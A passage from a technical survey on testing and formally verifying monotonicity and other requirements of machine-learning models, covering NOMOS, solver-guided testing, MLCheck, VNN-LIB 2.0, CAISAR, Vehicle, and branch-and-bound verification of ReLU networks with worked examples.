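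The results for German credit and for COMPAS, a dataset about whether offenders commit further crimes, are the same in both versions. The table gives the average number of distinct violations that the tests found when they raised or lowered each input. For credit history, "raised" means a worse history.

| Dataset and input | Network, raised | Network, lowered | Tree, raised | Tree, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
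| Credit: amount requested | 0.0 | 0.0 | 122.3 | 75.4 |
| Credit: credit history | 78.1 | 122.8 | 8.0 | 31.2 |
| Credit: years of employment | 13.5 | 30.9 | 9.1 | 40.9 |
| Credit: installment rate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Credit: job level | 47.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS: felonies | 42.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS: misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS: prior offences | 0.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
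| COMPAS: other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| COMPAS: repeat offender | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS: violent repeat offender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Christakis and colleagues count raising and lowering an input as two properties, although the two are equivalent as requirements on all possible inputs. If adding a felony to a record lowers the predicted risk, then removing it raises the risk, so the same pair of records violates both rules. Yet the network averages 42.9 violations when the tests add felonies and none when they remove them. The difference must come from the choice of test cases. Every test starts from a real record in the test data, and presumably few of those records have felonies to remove.

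This affects how to interpret the six properties that no model violated. The models satisfied four of them trivially, by almost ignoring the relevant input, which was either the installment rate (loan installments as a percentage of disposable income) or whether a person is a repeat offender.

The other two properties concern removing felonies and removing the mark of a violent repeat offender. Christakis and colleagues suggest that the training data was enough to make the models satisfy them. This conflicts with the table, where both models violated the equivalent rules about adding a felony or the mark. If each row counts as one requirement, at least one model violated nine of the eleven, and the models satisfied the remaining two only because they almost ignored the input.

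A tester can detect trivial satisfaction by also counting how often the two outputs differ. If the decision never changes in 5,000 tests of the installment rate, the tests provide little evidence about the direction of its effect. A bank that expects the installment rate to matter also needs to require that it change the decision for at least some applicants. This requirement is not a k-safety property when the inputs can take infinitely many values, because no finite set of runs can show that an input never matters.

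### Training on the violations

Christakis and colleagues also examined whether violations can help train a better model. They trained ten LunarLander policies with PPO, a standard algorithm, and ten with a modified version. In ordinary training, each practice game starts from a random state. The modified version paused at regular intervals to test the current policy and stored the states in which the policy violated a requirement. Later practice games started from these states with gradually increasing probability. The algorithm gave priority to the most recent failures but kept older ones so that the policy would not lose what it had learned.

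Policies were saved throughout each training run, and the runs were compared in ten pairs. One comparison used the policy with the fewest violations from each run, and another used the policy with the highest reward.

| Policy selected from each run | Average violations, ordinary | Average violations, modified | Pairs with fewer violations after modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations | 16.7 | 10.9 | 8 of 10 (2 ties) |
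| Highest reward | 22.7 | 18.4 | 7 of 10 |

Modified training did not make the policies worse at landing. In nine of the ten pairs of highest-reward policies, the one from modified training had the higher reward. However, even the best policy had two violations, and in three pairs the policy from modified training had more violations than its counterpart. The study covers only one game, and Christakis and colleagues present it as a test of feasibility. Other training methods also use counterexamples, and some can guarantee that the finished model satisfies the requirement.

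### Testing guided by a solver

NOMOS chooses its test cases without regard to how the model works, so it can easily miss a violation that affects few inputs. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) introduces verification-based testing, which searches for violations more deliberately. It works on black-box models, which the tester can run but not inspect.

The method first runs the model on many inputs, mostly random ones, and fits a decision tree to the answers. The tree roughly approximates the model, and its simple structure makes it easy to analyse. The method then builds a logical formula with arithmetic that is true when the tree's predictions for two inputs break the monotonicity requirement. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can be true, returns a pair of inputs that satisfies the formula if one exists.

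Sharma and Wehrheim illustrate the search with a decision tree for loans. The inputs that matter are yearly income in thousands of dollars and the length of the applicant's current contract:

| Contract length | Income | Predicted loan |
|---|---|---|
| under 10 | under 30 | none |
| under 10 | 30 or more | high |
| 10 or more | under 50 | medium |
| 10 or more | 50 or more | high |

A longer contract should never lead to a smaller loan. The solver returns two applicants with an income of 30 and contract lengths of 9 and 10. The tree predicts a high loan for the shorter contract and a medium loan for the longer one. In the five training examples behind this tree, loans never decrease as contract length increases, so the violation arises only from how the tree generalises.

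A pair that violates the requirement in the tree may not violate it in the real model, because the tree is only an approximation. The method therefore runs the model on the pair. If the model also violates the requirement, the pair is a counterexample. If it does not, the tree and the model disagree on at least one input in the pair. Wherever they disagree, the method adds the model's outputs to the data and fits a new tree, which should be more accurate in the region the solver is searching.

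Fitting a new tree after every failed pair would be slow, so the method first collects a batch of related candidates. One way is to forbid the solver from reusing a value it has already returned. In the loan example, excluding a contract length of 9 leads the solver to return 8, then 7, and so on. The other is to reverse the conditions along the pair's path through the tree, one at a time, which moves the search to other branches.

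Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of model on ten datasets and tested the resulting 90 models with up to about 1,000 test cases each. They compared their method with two others that do not use a solver. Property-based testing, which they ran with a tool called Hypothesis, generates inputs and checks a property written by the user. Adaptive random testing also generates pairs at random, but keeps those farthest from the pairs it has already chosen, so that the tests spread over the input space.

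| Method | Models with a violation found, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Verification-based testing | 68 |
| Adaptive random testing | 58 |
| Property-based testing | 42 |

All three methods confirm violations by running the model, so every violation counted is real. Verification-based testing was also the fastest on all 90 models, despite the time it spends fitting trees and calling the solver.

LightGBM, a program for training sets of decision trees, has an option to enforce monotonicity. Sharma and Wehrheim switched this option on, so all ten LightGBM models should have been monotone. Verification-based testing found violations in two of them, while the other methods, including testing with random pairs, found none. The violations were rare, and the method had to refit its tree an average of 35 times for one model and 18 for the other, whereas most of the other models with violations needed at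 most ten refits.

The method also missed violations in nine models where at least one of the other methods found some. All nine came from two datasets on which the models had low accuracy, and Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the trees generalised from this data differently from the models they were copying. Together, the three methods showed that at least 77 of the 90 models were not monotone. The methods are worth combining because testing a few hundred random pairs takes little computation and does not depend on how well a tree copies the model.

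### MLCheck

Only the formula given to the solver is specific to monotonicity, so the same search can work for other requirements. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) lets the user write the requirement, with an "assume" statement for the precondition and an "assert" statement for the postcondition. For the income rule, the user would assume that x2 differs from x1 only in having a lower income, and assert that d2 ≤ d1.

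This resembles a NOMOS specification, but the user does not have to describe how to construct x2, because the solver finds both applicants from the conditions alone. For the solver to do this, MLCheck must be able to translate the requirement into a formula over the model's inputs and outputs. A NOMOS specification does not have this restriction and can call any Python function, including one that plays a whole game.

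MLCheck can also use a small neural network instead of a decision tree as its copy of the model. A network may imitate some models better, but it is harder for a solver to analyse, which limits how large the copy can be.

Sharma and colleagues tested MLCheck on three kinds of requirement. The first was fairness, which allowed a comparison with tools made specifically for fairness testing. The second concerned models that assign several labels at once, where the labels have known relationships. For example, if every professor is a person, a model that labels somebody a professor should also label them a person. The third concerned trojan triggers, which are particular input values that an attacker has trained a model to answer with a chosen output. Although MLCheck was built to test requirements in general, it could outperform specialised testing tools in a similar amount of time.

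The last two kinds of requirement concern single runs, so a solver-guided search covers both requirements about one input and requirements that compare several. The number of runs only determines how many copies of the tree or network the formula contains.

### What passed tests show

Suppose 5,000 independent tests of the income rule find no violation. If more than 0.06 percent of the pairs that the test program generates broke the rule, the chance of finding none would be less than 5 percent. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that violations are rare among these pairs, though some may exist. Violations could be more common among its future applicants, who may differ from the people in the test data.

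The limit on what the tests cover can be severe. The German credit dataset has 1,000 records, and Christakis and colleagues kept a third of them for testing. With 5,000 tests per property, each of these records was used about fifteen times on average. More tests would have tried more changes to the same records but added no new starting points. Reusing a small set of records is also probably why removing felonies appeared to be safe.

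A monotonicity tester with a guarantee must accept every monotone function and, with high probability, reject any function that is far from monotone, meaning that its output would have to change on at least a share ε of the inputs to make it monotone. *Testable Testing* (2026) derives such a tester for functions of n yes-or-no inputs when every combination of inputs is equally likely. It needs n^O(√n/ε) examples, which for large n is far fewer than the 2^n possible inputs but still grows faster than any fixed power of n. The paper extends the approach to numerical inputs that are statistically independent, but a loan model's inputs are not, since income and debt tend to be related. Even where the guarantee applies, the tester may accept a non-monotone function if changing its output on a share of inputs smaller than ε would make it monotone.

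In verification-based testing, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" when it finds no violation. This proves that the decision tree is monotone, but the model may still behave differently from the tree. For 7 of the 90 models in Sharma and Wehrheim's experiment, the solver found no candidates in the first tree, so the method stopped without testing a single pair on the model. Reporting these cases as passed would be misleading.

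*Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) addresses a related problem in models that imitate physical simulations. A relation between two outputs may be valid only under certain physical conditions, so testing it outside those conditions provides no evidence about the model. The method screens each relation before testing and distinguishes six outcomes: pass, fail, skipped, outside the relation's domain, numerical-tolerance problem, and inconclusive. A bank could use a simpler version for its own rules by reporting separately how many pairs met the precondition, how many changed the decision, and how many broke the postcondition.

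Proving that no violation exists requires analysing the model itself, which can be hard. For ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that deciding monotonicity is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but every known method for ruling out counterexamples takes time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Many networks are much easier to analyse.

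## Languages that state requirements for proof tools

A NOMOS specification can contain any Python code because the test program runs that code. The test program also runs the model to get its outputs, so it doesn't need a definition of what the model file means. A verifier has to cover inputs on which nobody will ever run the model, so it needs a definition of the function that the file represents and a requirement with exactly one mathematical meaning.

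Most verifiers read neural networks from files in the ONNX format. An ONNX file describes a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as multiplying by a matrix or taking max(0, z), and whose edges carry arrays of numbers, or tensors, between them. *The CAISAR Platform* counts 193 such operations. The ONNX standard explains them informally and changes often, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of the format mathematically, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

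### VNN-LIB 1.0

The usual format for the requirement is VNN-LIB, which the annual verification competition VNN-COMP has used since its second edition. Suppose the loan model is a network that computes a score from income, debt and late payments, and the bank grants a loan when the score is at least 0.5. A query for "no income, no loan" in version 1.0 looks like this:

```
; inputs: income, debt, late payments
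(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 0.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 100000.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X2) (<= X2 20.0)))
; output: a score high enough for a loan
(assert (>= Y0 0.5))
```

Names that begin with X stand for the network's inputs, and names that begin with Y stand for its outputs. The operator comes before the numbers it applies to, so `(<= 0.0 X1)` means 0 ≤ X1. Together, the four assertions describe a counterexample, which is an applicant with no income who gets a loan. The query is satisfiable if such an applicant exists and unsatisfiable if the rule holds. The variables range over all numbers between the bounds, so a proof covers every whole number of late payments, but a counterexample may have a fractional number of them, such as 2.5.

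Roy and colleagues list several defects of this format. It has no formal syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools came to accept slightly different files. It has no types, so a user can't specify whether the verifier should calculate with real numbers or with the rounded numbers that a computer uses. It also has no formal semantics, meaning no rule that turns each query into a precise mathematical problem, so nobody can prove that a verifier answers queries correctly.

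The fourth defect is that a query can describe only one network with one input tensor and one output tensor. Version 1.0 can express little even about such a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks whose designers had to move part of the requirement into the network. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacked, so its designers added them as extra layers. The benchmark for a taxiing aircraft relates the network's output to its input, so its designers copied the input into the output.

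The income rule compares two applicants, but X0, X1 and X2 can describe only one. The workaround is to apply self-composition to the model file by building a new ONNX file with two copies of the network, then to write the query for this larger network, which has six inputs and two outputs.

Roy and colleagues object to merging two copies of a network into one for verification. A verifier that receives the merged network has no record that its halves are identical, so it can't reuse results about one half for the other. The verifier also checks a file that the bank never runs, so if the merging program makes a mistake, the proof may not apply to the deployed model.

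### The income rule in VNN-LIB 2.0

In July 2025, Daggitt (2025) circulated a draft in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*. Ann Roy and Allen Antony, two master's students at the University of Western Australia, had developed it with help from the Italian team behind the original format. Daggitt (2025) announced the finished standard that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026.

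A query now has three parts: a line with the version number, one or more network declarations, and the assertions. After the version line, the income rule becomes:

```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input x real [3])
  (declare-output s real [1]))

(declare-network loan_copy
  (equal-to loan)
  (declare-input x2 real [3])
  (declare-output s2 real [1]))

(assert (and (>= x[0] 0.0) (<= x[0] 200000.0)))
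(assert (and (>= x[1] 0.0) (<= x[1] 100000.0)))
(assert (and (>= x[2] 0.0) (<= x[2] 20.0)))
(assert (>= x2[0] 0.0))

(assert (< x2[0] x[0]))
(assert (== x2[1] x[1]))
(assert (== x2[2] x[2]))

(assert (< s[0] 0.5))
(assert (>= s2[0] 0.5))
```

The declarations introduce two applicants, x and x2, and their scores, s and s2. The line `(equal-to loan)` means that both declarations refer to the same model file. The first four assertions limit the inputs to the range that the bank accepts. The next three are the precondition that x2 has a lower income than x but the same debt and number of late payments. The last two mean that the bank refuses x a loan and grants x2 one.

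This query follows the grammar that Roy and colleagues published. The `equal-to` line comes directly after the network's name, all declarations precede all assertions, and the two declarations have matching shapes and types. Every comparison has two sides and contains at least one variable. Names consist of letters, digits and underscores, so the copy can't be called `loan-copy`. (An example in the paper itself breaks this rule by naming a network `f-copy`.)

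The assertions state the negation of the income rule because a verifier searches for values that make all the assertions true. The rule has the form "for all x and x2, if P then Q". It is false exactly when some pair satisfies P but not Q, so the query combines P with the negation of Q. Q is "if x gets a refusal, so does x2", and its negation is "x gets a refusal and x2 gets a loan". If the query combined P with Q instead, a single pair of applicants who both get refusals would satisfy it, which reveals almost nothing about the model.

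The query also depends on the difference between < and ≤. According to CAISAR's manual, the verifiers Marabou, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN do not accept strict inequalities, so CAISAR treats < as ≤, although this is incorrect in general. In the loan query, this would allow x and x2 to be the same applicant, whose score of exactly 0.5 would count as both refused and accepted. A ReLU network's score changes continuously, so if the network refuses some applicants and accepts others, some input between them usually scores exactly 0.5. The verifier could then report a violation for almost any useful model.

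A small margin avoids this. With `(<= s[0] 0.499)` in place of `(< s[0] 0.5)`, the same applicant can't satisfy both conditions. But a proof then wouldn't cover refused applicants who score between 0.499 and 0.5.

### Comparing two models and looking inside one

When a bank retrains its model, the old and new networks often have the same structure but different weights. The second declaration can then use `isomorphic-to` instead of `equal-to`. Suppose the two scores, a and b, should differ by at most 0.05 for every applicant. The query makes the inputs equal and adds the negated requirement:

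```
(assert (or (> (- a[0] b[0]) 0.05)
            (> (- b[0] a[0]) 0.05)))
```

Isomorphic networks need matching shapes, but their numeric types may differ, so a query can compare a network with a compressed version that stores its numbers less precisely. Both `equal-to` and `isomorphic-to` allow a verifier to apply results about one network to the other, which merging the files had prevented. If the old and new models have different structures, the query can declare them as two unrelated networks.

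A declaration can have several inputs and outputs, such as an image and a list of facts about it. It can also use `declare-hidden` to name a value computed inside the network so that assertions can refer to it. For example, if a network has an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that works from the compressed version, a requirement can limit what passes between them.

Without hidden values, a declaration describes only the shapes and types of the network's inputs and outputs. The user supplies the model file separately, and its inputs are matched to the declared ones by order. A bank can therefore export its model again, with new internal names, and reuse the query unchanged. A query with `declare-hidden` has to name a tensor inside the file, so it must change if that tensor's name does.

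### What the model file means

The types in a declaration determine which arithmetic the verifier should use. With `float32`, the query is about the network as a computer runs it, with 32-bit rounding. With `real`, the user lets the verifier ignore rounding, as many verifiers do anyway, and accepts that a proof may not hold for the running program. A query cannot mix the two, and the standard doesn't convert between types automatically.

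For the `float32` query to have a precise meaning, somebody has to define what each ONNX operation computes. Roy and colleagues could not wait for the ONNX working group, and they did not want to rewrite VNN-LIB after every ONNX release. They introduced the notion of a network theory, which is a list of what any model format must supply:

- its numeric types, and the set of values that each type stands for;
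- the arithmetic and comparisons on those values;
- a way to refer to the outputs of a model's nodes, and a rule for when two models are isomorphic;
- the mathematical function that each model computes.

The definition of VNN-LIB uses this list without fixing its contents. Each ONNX version corresponds to a different network theory, and the verifier reads the version from the model file. `real` queries also use a network theory, which interprets the same model files as functions on real numbers. In principle, the standard could also work with another model format, such as PyTorch's.

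This makes the query language precise but leaves the ONNX operations informally defined. Two verifiers could follow VNN-LIB 2.0 and still give different results for the same model if they implement one of its operations differently. A formal definition of the ONNX operations would settle such cases and could replace the informal one without any change to VNN-LIB.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical definitions and proofs. This rules out many ambiguities and contradictions that are easy to overlook in prose. The Agda version gives developers the definitions they would need to prove a verifier correct, but it doesn't show that any existing verifier is correct.

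### Adoption by late 2026

VNN-COMP 2026, which took place in July, had 30 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that all of them came with VNN-LIB 2.0 files. Of these, 26 also had a 1.0 version, including all 24 in the regular track. The other four existed only in version 2.0:

| Benchmark | Subject, as its name indicates | Networks | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| monotonic_acasxu_2026 | monotonicity of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks | 31 | 50 |
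| isomorphic_acasxu_2026 | networks of the same structure | 50 | 50 |
| adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026 | cruise control with nonlinear conditions | 1 | 50 |
| smart_turn_multimodal_2026 | a network with several kinds of input | 1 | 50 |

These four contributed 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. Most of the others could have been written in the old format, so the number of 2.0 files overstates how much the new features mattered.

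Thirteen tools took part, and six of them entered the monotonicity benchmark: α,β-CROWN, CORA, n2v, PyRAT, SuperSimple and vibecheck. PyRAT's developers had added support for multiple inputs and networks, and a new tool called Agate was built to read 2.0 files, while SobolBox read only version 1.0. If a tool did not support a construct, it used the 1.0 file when there was one. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

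To make the change easier, the standard's developers provide parsers for several programming languages. Some are up to 1,000 times faster than those in existing verifiers, according to Daggitt. The standard also includes a command for listing the features a verifier supports. VNN-LIB's solver database collects these lists so that users can search for a tool that handles a particular kind of query.

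### The embedding gap

The loan queries above measure income in dollars, but most networks don't. Training tends to work better when all inputs have a similar size, so developers rescale them first. Suppose the bank's software subtracts 50,000 from each income and divides the result by 20,000 before it runs the network:

| Income in dollars | Network's input |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 |
| 11,000 | −1.95 |
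| 15,000 | −1.75 |
| 50,000 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 7.5 |

If the model file contains only the network, the first query above is wrong. Its line `(and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 0.0))` sets the scaled income to 0, so the verifier checks applicants who earn 50,000. The error in the query for the income rule is harder to notice. Scaling preserves the order of incomes, so "lower income" keeps its meaning, but the range from 0 to 200,000 is read as scaled values and covers incomes from 50,000 to about 4 billion dollars. A verifier could therefore prove this query unsatisfiable even if the model refuses somebody who earns 15,000 and would accept them at 11,000.

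Researchers call this difference between the quantities that experts reason about and the numbers that a verifier checks the embedding gap. The ACAS Xu networks have it too. Property φ1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" to 1500, but the network's raw output uses a different scale. With the constants in *The CAISAR Platform*, the limit for the verifier is (1500 − 7.52) / 373.95, or about 3.99. An aircraft expert could not tell from 3.99 whether the query is right.

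Scaling also changes rules that relate two inputs. Suppose the network takes the requested amount as well, and the software subtracts 20,000 from it and divides by 10,000. If I and A are the scaled income and amount, "the amount exceeds five times the income" becomes

10,000A + 20,000 > 5 · (20,000I + 50,000), or A > 10I + 23.

VNN-LIB 2.0 supports enough arithmetic to state this in dollars, with the applicant's income written as `(+ (* 20000.0 x[0]) 50000.0)`. However, whoever writes the query has to insert the constants everywhere, and no tool checks that they match the ones in the bank's software.

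### CAISAR

CAISAR, developed at the French research institute CEA-List, takes specifications in WhyML, the language of an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. A user loads one or more models from their files and writes `nn @@ x` for the output of network nn on input x. The user writes the requirement in its natural form, "for all x, if P then Q", and CAISAR produces the negated query. The user can also define a function once to rescale the inputs, and then state the requirement in the original units.

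Existing verifiers understand only simple queries about one network, so CAISAR edits the network. Take the requirement

for all x₀, x₁ and ε within given bounds: nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0.

The requirement involves two networks, one of which runs twice, and some arithmetic on the inputs. CAISAR builds a single network, nn₃, that performs the whole calculation, and the requirement becomes nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0. Version 1.0 also required this merging, but here a program does it systematically. CAISAR can pass the query to six verifiers made for learned models or to three general SMT solvers. It also translates support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into networks, and handles tree ensembles separately.

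The edited networks are harder to verify. The developers checked the ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network, first in scaled form and then in the original units. PyRAT proved six properties in scaled form but only two in the original units, and ran out of time on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, gave the same answers in both forms on seven properties and crashed on the other three. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to four properties that have none, in one case even in scaled form.

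Requirements that involve two models were even harder to verify. Every verifier ran out of time on the requirement that two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.125. Another requirement covered two networks in sequence, with the first one's output used as the second one's input. Marabou's Python version reported that this requirement fails, while PyRAT and nnenum reached no answer in an hour. CAISAR therefore lets people state many requirements that current verifiers cannot decide.

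### Vehicle

Vehicle is a small functional programming language for requirements on neural networks. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe how its compiler works. The central part of the income rule could look like this:

```
@network score : Tensor Real [3] -> Tensor Real [1]

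refused : Tensor Real [3] -> Bool
refused x = score (scale x) ! 0 < 0.5

@property incomeRule = forall x . forall y .
  valid x and valid y and lowerIncome x y and refused x
    => refused y
```

The first line declares a network with three inputs and one output, and `! 0` selects the first element of a tensor. The bank would define `scale`, `valid` and `lowerIncome` in the same file, with all incomes in dollars. The types let the compiler reject mistakes, such as giving the network two inputs, before any verifier runs. As in VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification does not name a model file. The user supplies the file at compile time, according to Vehicle's *Networks* manual page.

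The compiler can turn the same specification into a loss function, which measures violations during training, or into queries for Marabou. It can also export the requirement to an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of the mathematical proofs people write in it. Vehicle supports the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

A theorem prover is useful when the network is part of a larger system. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a car on a straight road in a cross-wind. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and a sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. From the new reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, a network calculates how much to change the car's sideways velocity. The requirement on the network is

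if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

Marabou can check this requirement because it concerns single runs of the network. The rest of the argument is ordinary mathematics. The equations of motion imply that the car's next position is the sum of three terms: the change in the wind (at most 1), the sensor errors (at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75), and the network's deviation from −2x₀ + x₁ (less than 1.25). The car is therefore less than 3 units from the middle of the road. The next reading is then at most 3.25, so the requirement applies again and the argument repeats at every step. The theorem prover checks this induction, which shows that the car never leaves the road.

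Vehicle keeps the network outside the theorem prover, which treats it as an unknown function that satisfies the requirement. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside a theorem prover supported only three operations and scaled poorly. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the verified model file, so the proof no longer passes if somebody replaces the file. With this design, the final proof depends on the Vehicle compiler and the verifier as well as the theorem prover, and an error in any of them could invalidate it.

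### What each language can express

These languages and their tools still can't handle some requirements. A bank might want every refused applicant to have some higher income at which they would get a loan. This combines "for every applicant" with "there is an income", but a VNN-LIB query can only test whether suitable values exist. WhyML and Vehicle can express the combination, but CAISAR can't translate it directly, and Vehicle's compiler reports an error when it finds one.

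| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the requirement | negated | negated | direct | direct |
| Several runs or several models | only in a merged file | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditions that relate inputs to outputs | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Values inside the network | no | yes | no | no |
| Original units, such as dollars | converted by hand | as arithmetic in each assertion | yes, with functions | yes, with functions |
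| Numbers | unspecified | chosen by the user | 64-bit floating point | real |
| "For every … there is …" | no | no | can be written, not checked | can be written, not checked |
| Kinds of model | neural networks | neural networks | neural networks, support vector machines, tree ensembles | neural networks |
| Use beyond verification | none | none | none | training, theorem provers |

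## Proving requirements for neural networks

A query for the income rule describes a pair of applicants who would violate it, and the verifier must find such a pair or prove that none exists. For a ReLU network, it can do this by analyzing linear functions. Each unit outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. As long as no unit switches between these states, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs.

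### Two networks small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

Let x be an applicant's income on some scale and f(x) the score. Up to x = 1, the second unit is off and f(x) = x. Above 1, it is on and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The score rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls to 0 at x = 2, so these two incomes are a counterexample to monotonicity.

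Replacing the factor 2 by 0.5 gives a second network:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1).

Now the score is x up to 1 and 0.5x + 0.5 above it. A plot would show at once that it always rises, but nobody can plot a network with twenty inputs. A proof that also works for larger networks takes two copies of g, runs one on x and the other on x′, assumes x ≤ x′, and shows that D = g(x′) − g(x) is never negative. Each copy has two linear pieces, which makes four combinations:

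| x | x′ | D | Why D ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1 | at most 1 | x′ − x | x ≤ x′ |
| at most 1 | at least 1 | 0.5x′ + 0.5 − x | 0.5x′ + 0.5 ≥ 1 ≥ x |
| at least 1 | at least 1 | 0.5(x′ − x) | x ≤ x′ |
| at least 1 | at most 1 | 0 | possible only if x = x′ = 1 |

The same procedure finds the fault in f. When both incomes are at least 1, D = x − x′, which is negative whenever x < x′.

For each row, standard software can quickly check whether the linear inequalities have a common solution, but there can be a huge number of rows. A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and two copies have up to 4ⁿ, which is about 1.1 trillion for 20 units. Many combinations are impossible, or nearly so like the last row, but the verifier has to determine which.

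Placing two copies of the network side by side in this way is called self-composition. The pair counts as one larger network, so any verifier that handles rules about single runs can attempt the proof.

### Bounding each copy, and bounding the difference

To avoid checking every combination, verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges from layer to layer. For g, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so g(x) lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is wider than the true one, [0, 1.5], but it is still enough to prove that the score never exceeds 3.

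Even the exact output range is not enough to prove monotonicity here. If both outputs lie in [0, 1.5], we can conclude only that D ≥ 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. Reaching that value would require x′ = 0 and x = 2, which the precondition x ≤ x′ forbids, but bounds calculated separately for each copy of the network do not account for this constraint. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces raises the bound, but it stays below zero however short the pieces are. For example, if x and x′ both lie between 1 and 1.01, separate bounds give D ≥ −0.005.

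The remedy is to follow the difference between the copies through the network. Let d = x′ − x, which is at least 0. When the input of a ReLU unit rises by some amount, its output rises by somewhere between zero and that amount. The first unit of g is always on, so its output rises by exactly d. The output of the second rises by some e between 0 and d. Therefore

D = d − 0.5e ≥ d − 0.5d = 0.5d ≥ 0.

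This proves the rule for the whole range without splitting it into cases. For f, the same calculation gives D = d − 2e ≥ −d, which correctly fails to prove the rule.

### Branch and bound

Interval bounds lose precision even on a single copy, because they treat linked values as independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2]. Interval propagation bounds y₁ and y₂ separately by [−2, 2], which gives a bound of [−4, 4] on their sum.

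The error grows with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the inner units, the bounds barely changed for a two-layer network but changed by as much as 792 for a six-layer network.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by keeping every bound as a linear formula in the network's original inputs. A ReLU unit that may be on or off is not linear, so the method encloses it between two lines. If the unit's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is

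ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, which an optimiser can adjust to tighten the result. The bounds are always valid, so the method is sound. It is incomplete because they may be too loose to decide the question.

Branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the requirement, stop.
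2. Otherwise, run the real network on the inputs where the bound looks worst. If they violate the requirement, return them as a counterexample.
3. If they don't, choose a unit whose state is still open and split the problem in two. One part assumes that the unit is off, the other that it is on.
4. Repeat the procedure for each part. The requirement holds once every part is proved.

A third small network shows the procedure at work:

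h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

Its slope is 1, then 2, then 0.5, so it is monotone. If the outputs of the second and third units rise by e₂ and e₃, then D = d + e₂ − 1.5e₃. Both rises lie between 0 and d, so the bound is D ≥ −0.5d, which is lowest for x = 0 and x′ = 2. The real network gives h(2) − h(0) = 2 there, so this pair is a false alarm. The bound is too low because it lets the third unit's output rise by the full d while the second unit's output stays put, which cannot happen. Splitting on the third unit in both copies leaves three parts:

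- If x′ ≤ 1, the third unit is off in both copies, and D = d + e₂ ≥ 0.
- If x ≥ 1, every unit is on in both copies, and D = d + d − 1.5d = 0.5d ≥ 0.
- If x ≤ 1 ≤ x′, the third unit is on only for x′. The second unit is on for x′ but may be on or off for x, so the upper line ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x takes its place. This gives D ≥ 0.5x′ − 1.5x + 1, which is at least 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.

The function has three linear pieces, so checking every pair of pieces for the two units would have taken nine cases. Three were enough because the second unit never needed to be split.

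The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021, calculates bounds for thousands of such parts at once on a graphics processor. Memory then becomes a limit, since a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39 percent without changing the bounds.

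### Confidence thresholds

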